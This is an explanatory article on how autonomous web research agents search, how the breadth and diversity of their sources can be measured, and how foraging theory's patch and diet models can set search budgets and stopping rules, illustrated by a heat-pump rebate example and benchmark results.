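# Measuring exploration and source diversity in autonomous web research agents

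## What a research agent does and what its search leaves behind

A research agent is an AI system that issues its own web queries, reads pages and writes an answer or report for a user. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity each offer one, usually under a label like "deep research". The user gets a finished text with citations, rather than the list of links to read that an ordinary search engine returns, and seldom looks at the search behind it. Anyone who relies on such a text has reason to ask how many sites the agent visited, and whether it stopped because it had enough information or because it kept returning to the same few sites.

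In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues already call these agents a new dominant interface between users and information. Firm usage numbers exist only for AI search as a whole. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reported in November that Adam Fry of OpenAI put ChatGPT's volume of search-like queries at roughly one-fifth of Google's. OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. The figure presumably includes a great many quick lookups.

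Research runs take longer than lookups. According to Google's developer documentation, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, most tasks should finish within 20 minutes, and the limit is 60. A typical task uses about 80 queries, and a more thorough version of the agent uses up to about 160. But when the presenter Mikah Sargent gave one question to four commercial agents in October 2026, they took only four to seven minutes (TWiT.tv, *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity*, 2026).

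### One assignment, from plan to report

Sargent asked which rebates and tax credits apply to a Sacramento homeowner who wants a heat pump, and what the homeowner should ask an installer. A simple research agent could be given this question.

The agent begins with a plan, here a list of four sub-questions about the local utility's rebate, any state programme, the federal tax credit, and the installer. It then writes a query, such as "Sacramento heat pump rebate 2026". The search tool returns ten results, each with a title, an address and a few lines of text (the snippet). The agent opens two of these pages, the utility's rebate page and an installer's blog. Their full text goes into the model's context, the text it draws on to produce its next step. The blog mentions a separate programme for low-income households, which the plan did not include, so the agent writes a new query about it. After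 six queries the agent has something on every sub-question, so it stops searching and writes the report.

Other products use much the same loop. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, describes research agents as converging on a cycle of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing, unlike older systems that retrieve once and then answer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) describes the process more formally. At each step the agent picks one of five actions (plan, search, read, analyse, synthesize), and the outcome changes the state from which it picks the next. Only searching and reading bring in outside information. The order and number of steps are not fixed. Google lets its agent determine how much searching and reading a question needs, and estimates that a typical task costs one to three dollars.

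### Surfaced, opened, cited

The trace is the ordered record of a run's queries, the results returned, the pages opened and the pages cited. A page is surfaced when it appears in the results, opened when the agent reads it in full, and cited when the agent uses it in the report. Suppose the six heat-pump queries returned 60 results, 12 of them repeats, so that 48 distinct pages were surfaced. The agent opened nine pages and cited seven in its report.

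The earliest losses are sources that no search returned, and they do not appear even in the trace. The city's page on permit fees never came up, because no query mentioned permits. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in scientific literature. They asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped their projects, or could have, and then had agents search for those papers in a collection of about 191,000. An agent that could query a search tool repeatedly came across only 46% of them, so it never had a chance to judge the rest. In a smaller trial, letting an agent read past the abstracts barely changed its score. That agent ran on GPT-4.1, an old model that the team chose because its training data ended before the projects' papers came out. Claude Fable 5.1, a far newer model that may have seen those papers in training, still placed only about half of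 the helpful earlier papers in its top 20.

An agent may not open a page that its search returns. The tax authority's page came eighth in one list, under a dull title, with a snippet that broke off before the relevant line. The agent chose a vendor's article with a dollar amount in the headline. Some agents can open only addresses that an earlier search returned, as the instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) require, so they can't open a page that no query returns, even if another page links to it.

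An agent can open a page and not cite it. The agent read about the state programme, found that its funding had run out, and left the programme out of the report. A homeowner who later hears of the programme cannot tell from the report whether the agent checked it or missed it.

Agents often cite pages that they have not opened and know only from snippets. Two of the seven citations in the heat-pump report are of this kind. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) counted such cases across 65 questions in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters, too short to include most of the qualifications in the body of a source.

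The same team tested whether reading would help by giving each model the full text of the documents it had cited and instructing it to match the strength of its claims to the evidence. The share of claims that an AI judge scored as materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Full text without the instructions reduced overstatement much less. So opening a page helps more than reading a snippet, provided that the agent also adjusts its claims to reflect the caveats it finds.

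*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) summarizes the path from surfaced to cited as one number, the share of retrieved documents that the answer cites. In the heat-pump run, the answer cites 7 of 48, or about 15%. A low share is not a fault in itself, since most search results need only a brief look.

### Breadth, diversity and quality

Search breadth is the number of distinct areas of the available information that a run reaches. For the heat pump, these might be utility rebates, state programmes, federal tax, permits and the choice of installer. Source diversity is how evenly the run's evidence is spread across distinct and independent sources. Answer quality depends on whether the text the user receives is correct, covers what the user needed, and contains only claims that the evidence supports.

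Search breadth and source diversity can easily occur separately. An agent could enter all five regions but take its evidence in each from the website of one national installer. Its search would be broad, but its sources would have almost no diversity. Another agent could issue a single query about the utility rebate and cite the utility, a consumer group that filed its own application, and a newspaper that interviewed recipients. Its sources would be diverse and independent, but its search would be narrow and its answer would omit the tax credit.

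For a good answer from a modest search, Sargent's test supplies a real case. He included ChatGPT's ordinary web search as a control.

| Tool | Minutes | Sources cited | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary web search | 2.5 | 12, mostly official | Correct on all key facts |
| ChatGPT, deep research | 4 | 7 | Wrong on the tax credit |
| Claude | 5 | 50, many repetitive or indirect | Generally correct |
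| Perplexity | 6 | 17, all official | Precise and up to date |
| Gemini | 7 | 40, mostly blogs and vendors | Needed significant corrections |

The control was the quickest and needed the least editing. Gemini cited more than three times as many sources and did worse, while Claude cited even more and did reasonably well. The table is not a ranking of products, because it covers only one question and TWiT.tv labels its article as AI-generated and human-reviewed. It does suggest that the kind of source mattered more here than the number.

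### Why the report is not enough to judge the search

A report can touch many topics and carry many links without a broad search behind it. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built trees of linked facts from Wikipedia and scored the reports of 16 agents on breadth (how well they cover the main directions of a topic) and depth (how far they follow each one). Agents that do well on one do not always do well on the other. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored higher than the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on depth (54.1 against 47.1) but lower on breadth (40.0 against 44.6). The breadth score describes the report, not the search that produced it. An agent can draw on a single encyclopedia article for a report on ten topics, or search forty sites and write only three paragraphs on one topic.

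The number of links in a report also doesn't show how widely the agent searched. The report doesn't show which queries the agent never issued, which pages it skipped, or which pages it read but didn't use. A report with seven links could come from an agent that opened nine pages or ninety. One agent in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) visited about 110 distinct pages per report on average and cited about 20.

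Users could answer most of these questions from the trace, but they often don't have it. By default, Google does not send developers even summaries of the agent's intermediate reasoning. Traces seem useful to people who get them. *Atlas* (2026) presents a tool for inspecting an agent's run, which six volunteers used for one to six hours each. They found the trace particularly useful for recovering decisions the agent had not pursued, and it contained details they could have missed in the chat. The sample is small, and volunteers probably like traces more than most people do.

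### Why broader is not always better

If the trace shows that a search was narrow, the assignment determines whether that is a defect. A user who wants today's rebate amount needs one official page, and reading nine more would only waste time. But if the user wants every source of funding for a heat pump, the agent has to search several regions of the web, and a run that enters only one has failed, however carefully the agent read.

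There is evidence of both too little searching and too much. *Characterizing Deep Research* treats broad exploration, rather than a long report, as the defining feature of the task. On a benchmark that demands such exploration, the systems under test issued only about half of the necessary queries. *OpenResearcher* (2026), an analysis of more than 97,000 runs, points the other way. Failed runs made 71.7 tool calls on average, nearly twice as many as successful ones, and most of the excess consisted of searches. The paper attributes the failures to inefficient or misdirected searching on hard cases. Hard questions probably cause both the long searches and the wrong answers, so these figures do not show that searching less would have helped. They do rule out reading a long search as a sign of success. (A tool call is also a unit of effort, and an agent can spend seventy of them in one region.)

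Gathering more evidence does not guarantee accuracy either. Singha Roy and colleagues found that systems that cited more documents tended to overstate more, but the correlation was modest and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It nearly disappeared within individual systems, so it more likely reflects other differences between systems than an effect of citing more documents.

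Some narrowing is deliberate. In *Slipstream* (2026), a research agent's instructions include "Start broad, narrow as you learn more" and direct it to widen its scope again at a dead end. An agent that follows them will search more narrowly in its last ten queries than in its first ten, as it should. The term "narrowing" is therefore useful only when it means a fall in search breadth or source diversity relative to a stated run or baseline.

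### Terms from foraging theory

The vocabulary for an agent's choices comes from biologists' work on when an animal should leave one feeding place for another. Optimal foraging theory analyses how animals trade the energy they gain against the time they spend. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applied this theory to people searching document collections. Pirolli and Card had noticed that useful information, like food, comes in clumps.

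A patch is a cluster of related information, such as one website or the results of one query, that yields less as the searcher uses it up. Pirolli and Card gave redundancy as one cause of the decline, since relevant documents partly repeat each other. In the heat-pump run, the utility's website is a patch. Its first page gives the rebate amount, its second gives the eligibility rules, and its fifth mostly repeats the first two. Marginal yield is the new useful facts gained from one more page or unit of effort in the current patch.

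Switching cost is the time, tokens or money needed to reach a new patch. (Tokens are the chunks of text that providers count to measure a model's usage.) For a person, it is mostly time and attention. For an agent, it depends heavily on the set-up. When Chen and colleagues replaced the live web with a local collection for training, the time an agent spent waiting for searches fell from 186 seconds per run to 0.8 seconds.

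Before opening a new page, the searcher has to estimate its value from cues such as its title, snippet or link text. This estimated value is called information scent. Azzopardi and Roegiest (2026) explain in *Information Farming* that a strong scent makes people more likely to explore a source, while a weak one may lead them to give it up. Scent can be misleading, as when the vendor's headline had a much stronger scent than the tax authority's dull title, although the tax authority's page was the better source.

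Azzopardi and Roegiest also argue that generative AI is turning information foragers into farmers, who plant a prompt and harvest a text without travelling between patches. This describes users well enough, but a research agent still has to travel. It can leave each patch too early, with useful pages unread, or too late, after several pages of repeats. Pirolli and Card borrowed the marginal value theorem, a rule for the best time to leave a patch, from the ecologist Eric Charnov.

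## Deciding how broad a search the assignment needs

Whether a narrow search is a defect depends on the assignment, so it is best to decide before the run what the search should cover. A well-written report's outline looks like the natural one, so few readers will think of a topic it left out. The expected breadth consists of a list of facets (the sub-questions a run must explore for its answer to succeed) and a budget, both of which depend on the kind of assignment.

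### Four kinds of assignment

The simplest assignment is to look up one fact, such as today's rebate from the Sacramento utility. The agent needs the correct figure from an authoritative page, and perhaps one check that the figure is current. The harmful mistake is to miss a correction or a newer page. Breadth matters little here, but an agent can still fail by giving up on a good route or sticking to a bad one. FutureSearch's *How Deep Research Agents Fail* describes both failures in early versions of commercial agents. OpenAI's agent had to find the original source of a claim about cybersecurity jobs. It could not read an interactive map, gave up, and named the wrong source, while Perplexity's agent persisted and found the right one. But when Perplexity's agent had to find the UK's excess deaths per million, it ran essentially the same search six times, which used up search budget without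 adding breadth. It needed to switch to a structured dataset, such as the one at Our World in Data.

When the user wants every member of a set, such as every programme that helps to pay for a heat pump, an agent gains from finding each new member but usually not from finding a second page about a known one. Any missing member can do harm, and the user can't detect the omission by checking the entries in the report. LiveDRBench, the benchmark in *Characterizing Deep Research*, has 20 questions of this type. One asks for all animated films, excluding anime, that have a critics' score of at least 95% and run for 80 to 85 minutes. Typically an agent must examine 80 to 140 candidates to find the 8 to 30 that qualify. On average, about 81% of the items that OpenAI's agent listed were correct, but it found only 53% of those it should have.

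A synthesis of a field, such as a report on what researchers know about heat pumps in cold weather, does not need every paper. Further searching helps when it finds a new line of work or a result that changes how the existing findings fit together. The report can omit a tenth field trial that agrees with the other nine, but it would mislead readers if it omitted a whole line of work, such as research on faulty installation. What the search should cover is also less certain than for a list, since two experts would probably disagree about which lines of work are essential.

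For a disputed question, such as whether a heat pump will lower this household's bills, the harmful omission is the best evidence against the report's answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that exposes agents to misleading evidence, models research as a search that the agent can stop at any point within a budget. The model distinguishes refutations that exist somewhere in the records from those the agent found and used before answering, since only the second kind protects the user. It also tracks which answers remain compatible with the true facts retrieved so far. By this measure, a search makes progress when it rules out one of those answers, so an eleventh source that repeats the majority view adds nothing. A disputed question may therefore need fewer sources than a synthesis, provided the agent uses some of its queries to look for evidence against the answer it expects to give.

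Many requests combine these types. Sargent's heat-pump question requires a list of programmes and then a fact about each one. It is easier to decide how broadly to search for each part than for the whole request.

### When another search stops paying

The search as a whole should continue while

p × V > c

where p is the chance that another search changes the user's decision, V is the value of that change, and c is the cost of the search. Changing the decision is a stricter test than finding something new. A fourth page that confirms the rebate adds evidence, but the homeowner will do the same thing with or without it.

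Suppose a search costs $0.20, and the chance of changing the decision is 2% for the first search and halves with each one after that. If $500 is at stake (a rebate the homeowner would otherwise miss, for example), the expected gain from the first search is 2% of $500, or $10. The next five searches have expected gains of $5, $2.50, $1.25, $0.63 and $0.31, all above the cost. The seventh has an expected gain of $0.16, so the agent should stop after six. If only $15 is at stake, the expected gain is $0.30 for the first search and $0.15 for the second, so the agent should stop after one.

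In general, if p₁ is the chance for the first search, search number n is worth running as long as p₁V/2ⁿ⁻¹ is greater than c. Doubling the stake justifies only one more search, so a rough guess at the stake is good enough. How fast the chance falls matters far more. If it fell by a tenth each time instead of a half, the $500 decision would justify 38 searches. Exhaustive lists take many searches partly because finding one member of a large set may barely reduce the chance of finding another.

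The condition accounts for only the next search, so it can end the research too early. One query may reveal the name of a programme, and a second may reveal whether the homeowner qualifies. Neither query alone changes the decision, so it makes sense to assess the two together, with their combined effort and one chance of success.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses a similar comparison for an agent that can also put its question to a human. Once the agent has asked, another search is worthwhile if it costs less than the chance of success multiplied by what success would save (the fee for the human's answer plus the cost of the expected wait). The chance of success depends on how many searches have failed, so the agent can simply stop after a set number of failures. In the paper's worked example, an agent that is waiting for an answer stops after five. A research budget should also allow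 for asking, because web searches won't reveal the homeowner's income, which may decide whether a programme for low-income households is open to them.

The weak point is that p is unknown before a run. Past runs on similar assignments can provide a starting value, and estimates of what remains unfound can help correct it during the search.

### Who pays for the search

People who search for themselves spend the time and money and get the benefit. Delegating the search to an agent divides these among different parties. Under a flat subscription, the provider pays for each extra search, while a developer who uses Google's agent pays by the task. The user waits for the report, reads and checks it, and loses out if the agent missed something useful, such as a rebate.

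Reading the results can be the largest of these burdens. According to a LessWrong post, *a guide for llm assisted web research*, the reports from OpenAI's and Google's research agents looked impressive but could be hard to parse. The guide found that ChatGPT with the o3 model and ordinary web search tended to do better than the alternatives, possibly because it often double-checked its findings. Double-checks are easy to cut from a budget because most of them change nothing, but the user still benefits from the few that do.

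In the example above, the user and the provider can have very different stopping points. The user, with $500 at stake, wants six searches. A provider on a flat subscription pays the same $0.20 per search, but if a better answer is worth only $15 to it in customer loyalty, it should stop after one. The user can also want fewer searches than the agent runs. If each search adds material that takes $0.50 worth of the user's time to read, the full cost per search is $0.70 and only four searches are worthwhile. A provider that charges by usage has no direct reason to count that reading time, and it earns more from a longer run.

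The agent bears none of these burdens. Its training, its instructions and any limits in the software around it determine when it stops searching. If training rewards long reports with many citations, the agent will probably keep searching after the user has enough information to decide. If training penalizes each token, it will probably stop too soon. This argument from incentives does not establish how any particular provider has configured its agent.

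### How much breadth agents achieve

*Characterizing Deep Research* (Java et al., ICLR 2026) defines deep research by its fan-out over concepts, or how many separate things the searcher has to look into. A question qualifies if a human expert who did not know the answer would have to process many roughly paragraph-length pieces of information, and if finding, processing or combining them takes real reasoning. The suggested thresholds are 20 pieces of information, at least 10 queries, and more than ten minutes of the expert's time.

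Whether a task requires research or just a lookup depends on what is already on the web. Listing all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women is a research task unless some page already has exactly that list, in which case it is a lookup. An agent or user can often check this with one or two searches before committing to a large budget.

Java's team measured coverage by counting necessary queries, the smallest set of queries that would discover and extract the information a question asks for. They also counted dependent queries to measure depth and independent queries to measure breadth.

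| System | Necessary queries covered | Dependent queries | Independent queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.0% | 34 | 64 |
| DeepResearcher (open source) | 53.4% | 5 | 5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 52.0% | 15 | 25 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 46.8% | 39 | 24 |

The paper first appeared in August 2025 and covers the three commercial agents as they were then (Gemini's ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro), so its scores are weak evidence of how today's products perform.

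Java and colleagues report that breadth of exploration correlates strongly with F1, a score that combines precision (the share of the system's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that the system found). OpenAI's agent had both the most independent queries and the highest F1, at 0.55. But a correlation across so few systems is weak evidence, and some results in the table don't fit it well. DeepResearcher covered slightly more of the necessary queries with about ten queries than Perplexity's agent did with 40 or Gemini's with 63. Visiting more websites did not reliably help either. On 19 questions about finding datasets, Perplexity's agent averaged more than 40 sources and an F1 of 0.41, while OpenAI's averaged more than 20 sources and an F1 of 0.55. The important factor seems to be whether the queries reach the parts of the topic that the question needs, which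 a raw count can't show.

Newer agents search more broadly, with mixed results. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the papers in each of 72 highly cited surveys of language model research an agent could find from the topic alone. The surveys' taxonomies contain about 53 papers each. Of the seven agents tested in November and December 2025, OpenAI's, built on o3, did best. The team later tested three newer agents on the same surveys.

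| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 35 | 20.9% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| Kimi-K3 (re-test) | 66 | 20.9% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (re-test) | 94 | 23.8% | 13.7% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max (re-test) | 171 | 25.1% | 8.0% | 12.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol listed 59 more papers per survey than o3 but found only about 1.5 more of the experts' papers. The comparison is not entirely fair to the newer agents, which received a neutral description of the topic instead of the survey's title and were told not to copy existing surveys. They may also have listed good papers that came out after the survey, which lower their measured precision although the survey could not have cited them. The recall differences are also small compared with the variation between runs. Over three runs, o3's recall averaged 17.8%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.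 Even so, the lists grew much faster than the number of expert papers in them. Someone compiling an exhaustive bibliography might accept 171 titles to gain two more important papers, but a reader who wants an overview of the field would be better off with o3's 35.

DRBench Pro, by Huang and colleagues, scores breadth and depth separately, whereas a list of papers doesn't distinguish them. Each of its 144 questions has a hidden tree of about 300 linked facts, with ten main branches. Breadth is the average score across the ten branches, so an agent can't raise it much by adding detail to one. Within each branch, the main fact counts for 60% of the score and the material beneath it for 40%. The depth score gives the most weight to the branches that the report develops furthest, and gives less credit for facts that lie beyond a missing link. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on both, with 53.1% for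 breadth and 61.9% for depth.

In one part of the study, seven models worked with the same copy of Wikipedia and the same budget. Each averaged between 9.9 and 11.6 searches, but their breadth ranged from 30.4% for Gemma 4 31B to 46.6% for Qwen3.8 Max. Qwen opened about 30 pages per question and Gemma about nine. Some of the difference in breadth came from the writing, since Qwen's reports were more than three times as long. When Huang and colleagues asked for about 1,200 words on 24 of the questions, the gap between the two models in overall coverage shrank from 17 points to 9. Breadth also depended on the set-up, and Qwen's was only 31.1% when it used its provider's own web search. Limiting the number of searches therefore controls cost but does not guarantee any particular breadth.

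### Writing down the facets and the budget

A budget is easy to add to an agent's instructions, but the agent may not use it as intended. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents rarely stopped searching because they had judged the results useless. Given a budget, they tended to stop at the deadline, whatever they had found. Permission to answer without evidence made one small model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier, but again without regard to the evidence. Stating the stopping rule or the cost of a search did not solve the problem either. On several models, a stated budget produced at least as many correct answers as a rule enforced by the software, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell why an agent stopped.

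The rule is safer when the software around the agent applies it. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that does this during training. After a set number of consecutive results with low usefulness, the system inserts an instruction to stop searching. If the agent tries to stop while recent results are still useful, the system can tell it to continue for one more step. In the main version, this second intervention requires the correct answer, which a user does not have, but the paper also describes variants that don't need it.

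A plan for a run can fit on half a page:

1. Write down the decision that the report will inform, and split the request into lookups, lists, syntheses and disputed questions.
2. List the required facets before reading any results. For a disputed question, include the best case against the expected answer. A second person or model may notice a facet that the first one missed.
3. For each facet, state what would settle it, such as an official page with a date.
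4. Estimate the stake and the cost of a search, including the user's time, and work out how many searches each facet justifies.
5. Have the software end work on a facet when the agent has settled it or has used up its allowance, and require the report to name any facet that remains open.

For the heat pump, the required facets are the utility's rebate, state programmes, the federal tax credit, permits, and questions for the installer. If a mistake on any of the three sources of money could cost $500, each justifies up to six searches. If permits and installer questions are worth $15 each, they get one search apiece. The limit is then 20 searches, or $4 at $0.20 each. The run in the earlier example used only six queries and never looked into permits, which one more search might have settled.

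## Calculating when to leave a source: the marginal value theorem

An agent limited to 20 searches still has to divide its effort among websites. It could read one page on each of many sites, or almost all of a few sites. Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) solves the equivalent problem for animals that feed in separate patches. It gives how long an animal should stay in each patch to get the most food per unit of time, including travel time between patches.

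Pirolli and Card adapted the theorem to information in 1995. Their patches were clusters of documents in Scatter/Gather, an experimental browser that sorted a large collection into groups of similar texts. They measured gain as the number of relevant documents a person had collected. Scatter/Gather listed the titles in a cluster in no useful order, so relevant ones turned up at a steady rate. Sorting the titles by relevance would put most of the good ones near the top, and people should then leave each cluster sooner. Search engines also sort their results, which is one reason a research agent gets less from each further page. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) developed the approach into separate models of patches, scent and the choice of items.

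### The condition for leaving

Let g(t) be the number of new useful facts the agent has gained after reading t pages in a patch. This is the gain function. Let T be the switching cost in the same unit, so that T = 3 if reaching a new patch takes as much effort as reading three pages. Each patch then costs t + T and brings in g(t), and the long-run rate of gain is

R = g(t) / (t + T)

The best stay is the t that makes R as large as possible. At that point the derivative of R is zero, which requires

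g′(t) × (t + T) − g(t) = 0

and therefore

g′(t) = g(t) / (t + T) = R

The left-hand side, g′(t), is the marginal yield. The agent should leave when the marginal yield has fallen to the long-run rate. Staying longer raises that rate only while the marginal yield is above it, just as a new mark raises a student's average only if it is higher than the average. The agent should therefore leave well before the patch is empty, because it can collect facts faster elsewhere, even counting the time it takes to get there.

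Biologists usually explain this with a diagram. *Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) describes it for a hummingbird drinking nectar. The horizontal axis shows time and the vertical axis shows gain. The gain function starts at the origin, rises steeply and then flattens. A straight line connects a point on the horizontal axis, at a distance T (the travel time) to the left of the origin, to a point on the curve. The slope of this line is R, the gain divided by the sum of the stay and the travel time. The steepest such line is tangent to the curve, and the point where they touch gives the best stay. If T grows, the starting point moves left and the tangent touches the curve further along, so the stay should be longer.

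### A worked example

Suppose that each website holds 12 useful facts, and that after t pages the agent has found

g(t) = 12(1 − e^(−t/4))

The first page brings in about 2.7 facts, the second about 2.1 and the eighth fewer than 0.5. The marginal yield is 3e^(−t/4), and the condition for leaving simplifies to

T = 4(e^(t/4) − 1) − t

The solution is t ≈ 2.5 pages when T = 1 and t ≈ 5.4 pages when T = 6. Computing the rate directly for different values of t confirms both.

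| Pages per site | Facts gained | Rate if T = 1 | Rate if T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.327 | 0.379 |
| 2 | 4.72 | 1.574 | 0.590 |
| 2.5 | 5.58 | **1.593** | 0.656 |
| 3 | 6.33 | 1.583 | 0.704 |
| 4 | 7.59 | 1.517 | 0.759 |
| 5.4 | 8.89 | 1.389 | **0.780** |
| 6 | 9.32 | 1.332 | 0.777 |
| 8 | 10.38 | 1.153 | 0.741 |

An agent that reads only whole pages should read three per site in the first case and five in the second. The rate changes slowly near its peak, so the agent doesn't need to leave at exactly the best time. With T = 1, reading anywhere from two to four pages per site achieves at least 95% of the best rate.

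With a fixed budget equal to the effort of reading 60 pages, the agent can visit about five sites and collect 47 facts when T = 6. When T = 1, it should visit about 17 sites and collect 96 facts. If T fell from 6 to 1 but the agent kept reading 5.4 pages per site, it would collect 83 facts from only nine sites. Compared with visiting 17 sites, it would lose 13% of the facts and nearly half of the breadth, so a count of facts alone would greatly understate the lost breadth.

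If every site becomes richer in the same proportion, the best stay does not change. With 24 facts per site instead of 12, the marginal yield and the long-run rate both double, and the best stay is still 2.5 pages. Pyke's prediction that foragers should spend less time per patch as average patch quality improves therefore does not hold in this case. The stay on a given site shortens when other sites improve and this one does not. If the rate available elsewhere rises from 1.59 to 2 facts per page, the agent should leave a 12-fact site after 1.6 pages. The stay also shortens when sites deliver the same facts sooner. If g(t) = 12(1 − e^(−t/2)), the best stay with T = 1 is 1.7 pages. *Information foraging theory* (Bryant, 2014), which proposes applying the theory to military intelligence analysts, reproduces the 1999 diagrams for faster gain within a patch and for shorter travel times, both of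 which reduce the best stay.

### Several kinds of site

Real websites differ in how much they hold. Let λ₁ be the number of sites of the first kind that the agent finds per unit of effort spent on searching, and t₁ the number of pages it reads on each, and likewise for the other kinds. The long-run rate becomes

R = (λ₁g₁(t₁) + λ₂g₂(t₂) + …) / (1 + λ₁t₁ + λ₂t₂ + …)

One more page on each site of the first kind adds λ₁ times its marginal yield to the top of the fraction and λ₁ to the bottom. That raises R only if the marginal yield is greater than R, and the same holds for every other kind. The best policy therefore satisfies

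g₁′(t₁) = g₂′(t₂) = … = R

The agent should leave every patch it enters at the same marginal yield, although the lengths of its stays will differ. Suppose the agent finds one site per unit of search effort, and half of the sites hold 12 facts and half hold 8. For the poorer sites, g₂(t) = 8(1 − e^(−t/4)). The best long-run rate is about 1.36. The agent reaches that marginal yield after 3.2 pages on the richer sites and 1.5 on the poorer ones. It takes 6.6 facts from each richer site and 2.6 from each poorer one, leaving about 5.4 behind in each.

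An agent that left official sites while they still yielded two facts per page, but stayed on blogs until they yielded half a fact, could gain more by moving effort from the blogs to the official sites. (This is also why the condition can help to detect a biased search.)

### Which sources to open at all

Some sources are not worth entering even for one page. Biologists use the diet model to predict which prey a predator should pursue, and Pirolli and Card applied it to choosing among clusters of documents. An agent using the model ranks classes of source by profitability, which is the expected gain from a source divided by its handling time. Handling time is the effort of opening, reading and checking a source once the agent has found it. The agent starts with the most profitable class and adds the next class only if its profitability exceeds the average rate of gain the agent already gets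 from the better classes.

That average has to include the effort of finding the better sources. The invented figures below are for the heat-pump question.

| Class of source | Facts per source | Handling effort | Profitability | Found per unit of searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official programme pages | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Consumer guides | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Installers' blogs | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

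If the agent opens only official pages, its rate is (0.25 × 6) / (1 + 0.25 × 2) = 1.0. The guides yield 1.5, which is less than the 3.0 an official page yields once found but more than the average of 1.0, so adding them raises the rate to 1.2. The blogs yield 0.5, which is below 1.2. Opening them as well would lower the rate to 0.89, because the agent would spend time on blogs that it could have spent finding something better.

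The number of blogs does not affect this decision. Pirolli and Card compare them to junk mail: if it is not worth reading, getting more of it does not change that. The model therefore justifies ignoring all installers' blogs, even when they fill the results list.

The abundance of the better sources does matter. If a better search tool found one official page per unit of effort instead of a quarter of one, official pages alone would give a rate of 2.0, and the agent should drop the consumer guides too. Easier searching can therefore lead an agent to visit more websites, according to the patch model, but fewer kinds of website, according to the diet model. The second effect could easily reduce source diversity more than the first increases it.

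The two models can also be combined. *The Rising Entropy of English in the Attention Economy* (2021) describes a procedure that adds patch types one at a time, recalculating the best length of stay in each and the overall rate after each addition. If the example with 12-fact and 8-fact sites also included 4-fact sites with the same shape of curve, their marginal yield would start at 1 fact per page, below the rate of 1.36, so the agent should not enter them.

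*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves a similar rule for how language-model agents should choose tools. If the values of the tools add up, the best set includes every tool whose value per unit of cost clears a threshold. When costs differ, relevance scores alone are not enough to find that set. The same reasoning applies to search results, where a 200-page regulatory filing may be the most relevant document and still have a lower profitability than a one-page summary.

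### How well animals fit the models

Charnov predicted that animals stay longer in a depleting patch when the next one is further away, and Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, reports that biologists have found this practically everywhere they have looked. Precise predictions have done much worse. Stephens and the biologist John Krebs tabulated 125 studies of the patch and diet models and found only 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, although about 64% of the studies did not set out to test for one. The diet model's prediction that an animal either always or never takes a given kind of prey has consistently failed, but animals usually prefer the more profitable prey.

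When animals deviate from the theorem's predictions, they mostly stay in a patch too long. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, reviewed 26 studies with quantitative tests. Behaviour differed from the prediction in 23 of them, and in 19 the animals usually overstayed. Nonacs then simulated foragers that took account of their energy reserves and of predators, and these also stayed longer than the theorem predicts. So some of the apparent overstaying was probably sensible, because the animals had more to consider than their rate of intake. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that artificial agents came close to the theorem's predictions through trial and error but also stayed in patches too long. Those agents foraged in a simulated environment, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a language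 model that reads websites.

### Where web research departs from the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the forager knows the average rate for its environment. Eliassen (2009) notes that the classic models often do not explain how an animal could arrive at the behaviour they recommend. A research agent starting on an unfamiliar topic has the same problem. If it expects a rate of 1.59 facts per page when switching sites actually takes six pages, it will leave each site after 2.5 pages and collect 0.66 facts per page instead of 0.78. Stephens stresses that the equality of marginal yield and average rate is a mathematical property of the best stay and not a procedure for finding it, so an agent that does not know the average needs a separate rule for when to leave.

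The theorem also assumes smooth diminishing returns. Green (1989), in *Putting Ecology Back into Optimal Foraging Theory*, objects that when a predator catches individual prey, its gains rise in steps, so the slope of the gain function is zero almost everywhere. Averaging over many patches smooths the curve but discards what the forager learns inside each patch. In Green's worked example, patches came in two sizes and varied greatly in how much prey they held. A forager that ignored its experience within the patch got about 43% less than the best possible rate, while one that failed to distinguish the two sizes got about 1% less. For a research agent, this suggests that noticing whether a site's first pages are any good can be far more useful than knowing in advance what kind of site it is. When patches vary in this way, leaving every patch at the same marginal yield may not be the best policy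 either. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) shows that when finds are few, the best strategy can be to stay until the patch is empty.

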